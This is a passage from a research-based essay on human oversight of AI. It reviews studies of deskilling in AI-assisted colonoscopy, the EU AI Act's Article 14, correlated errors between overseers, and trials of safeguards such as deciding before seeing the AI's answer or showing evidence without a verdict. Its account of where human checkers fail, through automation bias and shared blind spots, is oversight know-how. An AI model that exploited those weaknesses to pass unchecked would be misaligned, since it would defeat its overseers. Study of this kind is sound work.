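A further reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one would expect detection with AI to exceed the earlier rate. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed too, although this AI may simply have helped less than those in the trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

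A later prospective study in Norway tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

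| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no reliable difference between the first and last phases. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill.

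The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp after AI versus before is 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is close to the Polish result. The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI.

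A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in that the AI stayed in use. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies and did not randomize patients. Experience gained over the three years could also have hidden some loss of skill.

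Together, these studies leave it uncertain whether AI weakens unaided detection, and they give little reason to think any loss is permanent. None of them tests procedural adoption, since the systems marked spots on a screen and had no method that a doctor could copy. Budzyń and colleagues do cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image while the AI was on, but this change in how people search looks more like leaving part of the search to the machine than copying its procedure.

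### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Henrik's question about magnesium would not normally fall under these rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay alert to the risk of following the output automatically or trusting it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

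These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

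Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's requirement to enable awareness of automation bias will achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs among people who work for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Training, workload and motivation affect it, and the provider controls none of them. A violation would also be hard to prove. To show that an overseer relied on a system too much, a court would need to know what the overseer should have decided, and many of these decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

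An overseer who fully met the standard of awareness could still share the system's omissions. The article is about relying on a system's output. A cousin who wrote down a verdict before reading the assistant's advice would not be relying on that output, but the verdict might still lack the warning about antibiotics if the cousin had reached it by the assistant's usual steps. The European Parliament came closer to this problem during the drafting of the Act, when it warned that people who work with AI can miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the final recitals no longer explicitly recognize the risk of automation bias.

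One part of Article 14 does ask for something like independence. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the rule disproportionate. But separate people may still use the same method. In the earlier example, if two overseers each miss a fifth of the AI's mistakes independently, the mistakes that get past both fall to

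0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4 per cent

of cases. If both have learned the same procedure and miss exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 2 per cent, and the second overseer adds nothing.

### Understanding a procedure without depending on it

One reply to the independence argument is that overseers must know how a system works to check it. Article 14 rightly calls for this understanding. A cousin who knows that the assistant looks only for trials also knows that it will tend to miss interactions between medicines, and can look for those first.

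Knowledge of this kind could make an overseer better than independent. If the cousin is especially careful where the assistant is weak, ρ can be negative. With the original error rates and ρ at −0.1, both fail on

0.02 − 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.8 per cent

of cases, less than half the rate for independent errors. The cousin can be as fallible as before, as long as the mistakes fall on cases that the assistant gets right.

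To use this knowledge, though, the cousin needs another way of working. Understanding the assistant's procedure means being able to say what it does and where it is likely to fail, while procedural adoption means using it oneself. The cousin can do both without harm if they can still set the assistant's procedure aside and start with the customer's medicines. The danger is greatest for someone who has no other procedure, because they have stopped using their old one or learned the job with the assistant. Fischer and colleagues' theory gives some grounds for optimism about experienced people, since it holds that people assemble their procedures from parts to suit the situation. Experienced people could therefore add the assistant's steps without losing their own, though a trainee has fewer parts to draw on.

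Watching the assistant work probably doesn't give people the useful kind of understanding either. Levy and colleagues' participants read traces carefully and still could not tell which sentences mattered. Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment suggests that reading an AI's reasons can even lead people to use less of what they alone know, and much of an overseer's independence comes from that knowledge.

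*Augmentation or erosion* recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and had no way to notice the overall pattern. A pharmacist who approves one piece of advice at a time is in the same position. The cousin would probably learn more about where to look from a list of the assistant's mistakes in past tests than from another hundred narrated searches.

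An employer could also test whether the cousin still has a separate procedure by giving the cousin some questions without the assistant's report and recording the order in which the cousin looks things up. If the cousin still starts with the customer's other medicines, the cousin has kept a check that the assistant lacks, however well the cousin knows the assistant's steps.

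## Tests of ways to protect a user's own reasoning

A pharmacist who wants to keep their own procedure could use it on every case before opening the AI assistant's report. Researchers have tested this and other safeguards, including prompts to pause, displays that make reasoning easier to check, and tools that give evidence or hints instead of answers. Some made people defer less or find more mistakes. But none of the trials recorded the steps people took on a later task without AI, so there is no direct evidence that any safeguard preserves a person's own procedure.

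### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-ray images. Some saw an AI's answers from the start, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less in their final diagnoses, but they were also less inclined to say that it had made them faster and more confident. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so following it should have helped them a lot, but they gained little because they also followed its mistakes.

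*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar result with a language model. Clinicians deferred more to the model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, and especially when they saw its explanation first.

A trial with doctors found no clear advantage for answering before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first and scored 85 per cent. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical resources. They scored 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. The difference of about three points between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).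 On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

Deciding first also took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

This trial provides little evidence about protection from the AI's mistakes, because the AI alone scored close to 90 per cent and almost anything that made doctors follow it would have raised their scores. A better test would plant errors in the advice, as researchers did in the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those who got flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who got sound advice.

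Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's first answer can influence the AI. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses for the same case only 3 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore write down their own answer without showing it to the AI.

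A first answer does not necessarily survive contact with the AI's. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts who had made their own numerical estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's. The usual measure of such movement is

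weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and the experts moved towards the AI whether or not this improved their estimates. At that weight, about half of any error in the AI's estimate ends up in the final one. The weight alone is not proof of bias, because averaging two estimates is often sensible.

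People in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment also committed to an answer first, and they still moved towards the AI's answer after seeing its reasoning. An employer who wants the pharmacist's independent judgment should therefore keep a record of the first answer, and perhaps send any disagreement with the AI to a second pharmacist, instead of relying only on the revised answer.

The pharmacist would also need enough time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that having a language model from the start helped people short of time but hurt those who had enough. Working alone first had the opposite effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that experts relied more on the AI's estimate under time pressure.

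### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has tested which parts of an AI's work a human checker should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, given a verdict and estimated its confidence. Separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output, and one group had no help.

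The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence. Human checks matter most for these sentences because the AI judged only about 60 per cent of them correctly. Raters without help judged 69.3 per cent correctly, compared with 73.3 per cent for raters who saw only the search results and quotations. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy.

When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with the evidence scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for those without help. When it was wrong, the scores were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the verdict and the explanation scored 86 per cent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

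Showing raters evidence but no verdict therefore helped them detect errors and avoided the extra deference that came with the full output. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't show extra deference either, but the outputs didn't help them when the AI was right, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using the majority vote of human raters otherwise. This method was correct for 91.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences when the raters had the evidence, compared with 89.3 per cent when they had no help and 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. Practice may explain some of the two-point gain, because the raters who had the evidence took part in a later round that was open to people from earlier ones. In a still later round, practised raters without help brought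 the combined figure to 90.3 per cent.

By that last round, the evidence no longer improved accuracy. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, had become harmful, multiplying the odds of a correct judgment by

e^(−0.317) ≈ 0.73

This resembles the finding that worked examples help beginners but can hinder people who already know the method. An employer might therefore show evidence to a new pharmacist and let an experienced one work alone first.

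In the experiment, people checked single sentences, so the results do not show whether selected evidence would help the pharmacist notice what a whole report leaves out.

### Making the reasoning easier to check

Other researchers have kept the AI's reasoning on the screen and changed its layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 125 American undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text. The other groups could move through the same reasoning as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram linking each quantity to the next.

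Students with ordinary text judged 73.5 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for highlighted text, 82.5 per cent for code and 85.6 per cent for the diagram. Students using the interactive displays took about 58 to 60 seconds per solution, compared with 65 for ordinary text, although this difference was not significant.

However, nine of the ten solutions contained a planted mistake. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average for any group, so the displays may only have made students more suspicious. Students with the diagram also found the exact step that was wrong 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 per cent for those with ordinary text. This is better evidence that the diagram helped, because suspicion alone would not have shown students which step was wrong.

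Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave each person a fairer mixture of two right and two wrong solutions. A language model wrote its reasoning specifically for the person checking it. Each step stated its goal and the facts it relied on, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct that step and have the model redo the rest.

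The 37 people who used this version rated it higher than the 43 who read standard reasoning rated theirs, both for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the standard group. This difference was not significant, so the new format may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it improved error detection. Only 13 of the 37 ever recognized a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43.

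Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the new format made the reasoning about three times as long. Zhou and colleagues' displays mostly rearranged the same content, which may be why they worked better. Schröppel's result is another reason not to judge a display by how helpful people find it.

### Prompts, hints and questions

*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) tried to change what users do while they search. Forty students at the University of Texas spent up to 25 minutes using Perplexity, an AI search tool, to research how AI is affecting education. Half received prompts that seemed to come from the software, but a researcher was watching and deciding when to send them. The prompts asked, for example, whether an answer contained anything unexpected and what perspectives the student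 might be missing.

Students who got the prompts covered an average of 4.90 topics, compared with 2.60 for those who didn't. Eighty per cent of the students with prompts pursued an idea with follow-up queries, compared with 50 per cent of those without. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, but only one of those with prompts did. The prompts did not significantly increase the number of sources students opened or the total time they spent.

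The evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted advantages and disadvantages as separate topics, so a prompt about missing perspectives directly encouraged what they were measuring. The result for follow-up queries was only just significant (p = 0.047), and Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small samples, gives about 0.10 on the same data. The study also did not test whether students noticed more errors or deferred less to the AI. Like the short causal reasoning lesson in Asirvatham and colleagues' trial, the prompts seem to have produced more of one kind of thinking while people were using AI.

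Some students found that the prompts interrupted their train of thought, and they ignored them. When prompted to summarize the main points, one student asked Perplexity for a summary.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested chatbots designed to prompt users to think more. The researchers randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four versions. The first was a standard chatbot that simply answered. The second asked users to explain its answers in their own words, the third challenged them with counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the fourth gave hints. Participants used the chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their own understanding and answered a question, and a researcher marked their answer.

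People with the standard chatbot scored 1.90 out of 3 on the concept but rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5. Those who had to explain the concept back scored 2.36 and rated their understanding at 4.32, so their confidence was closer to their performance. Hints had the clearest benefit on the puzzle, where people who got them scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than people with the standard chatbot.

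Random assignment makes this stronger evidence for hints than the fraction experiments provided. But all three special versions also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries, which could explain part of the benefit. The test covered what people had just worked on, and it measured learning rather than deference or error detection.

The extra thinking did not significantly increase people's overall workload. The version with counterarguments demanded the most mental effort but caused the least frustration, perhaps because people could skip much of it. On average, they saw 2.5 challenges per task and answered only about 0.8. The effect on completion time is unclear. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who explained answers back finished the first task faster than those with the standard chatbot, but the sign of the reported statistic suggests that they took longer.

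One participant who had used the hints expected to "think back to your process with the bot" during an exam. That would be procedural adoption, probably of a useful kind, but the participant only predicted it. A tool designed to make people think for themselves could still teach many of them the same procedure.

Questions from an AI can also help with creative work. In a randomized experiment, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that a chatbot that asked users questions improved the quality and diversity of their ideas and increased their sense of ownership over those ideas. A chatbot that offered suggestions did not bring the expected improvement. Users found answering questions more demanding. The experiment did not test whether they later asked themselves similar questions.

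Paying people to be accurate is a simpler way to make them think harder. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people who saw AI advice declined to answer only 1 per cent of the time without a financial incentive and 7 per cent with one. With neither advice nor an incentive, people declined 35 per cent of the time, so payment restored only a small part of their willingness to admit uncertainty. Payment also made people who saw the advice more accurate and more likely to override the AI.

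### Redirecting the research

A user could also step in while the assistant is still working. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that users can stop and redirect at any point. The agent displays a running log of its actions and a diagram of how its findings depend on each other, next to the source material. Users can also select a conclusion and trace it to its evidence. In the paper's example scenario, a recruiter looking for company founders notices that the agent is searching for firms that do not exist, stops it, and tells it to work through the official list in order.

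Fifteen frequent users of AI research tools tried the system and rated it, on average, 4.80 out of 5 for making the agent's process clear and 4.40 for letting them steer it. Some complained about long waits when they traced a claim. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether users caught more errors or deferred less to the agent. The agent also scored well on standard tests of research ability, but it took them without human intervention, so the scores do not show that steering improves the results.

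Steering might even encourage users to adopt the agent's procedure. A user who follows and corrects each step and decides what comes next is much more engaged than one who waits for the report. If the educational theories are right, that user is more likely to learn the procedure, and to leave out whatever the agent usually leaves out.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes letting people edit a shared record of a conversation and the AI's available reasoning. A user could dispute an assumption or exclude a passage, then continue from the revised record while keeping the original for comparison. The prototype lets people view and navigate the record, but it doesn't yet support edits that change what the model does next. Even if it did, deleting a passage might not remove its influence, because later answers may have repeated it.

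Conklin and North have not yet reported results from users. They plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning, and to measure separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.
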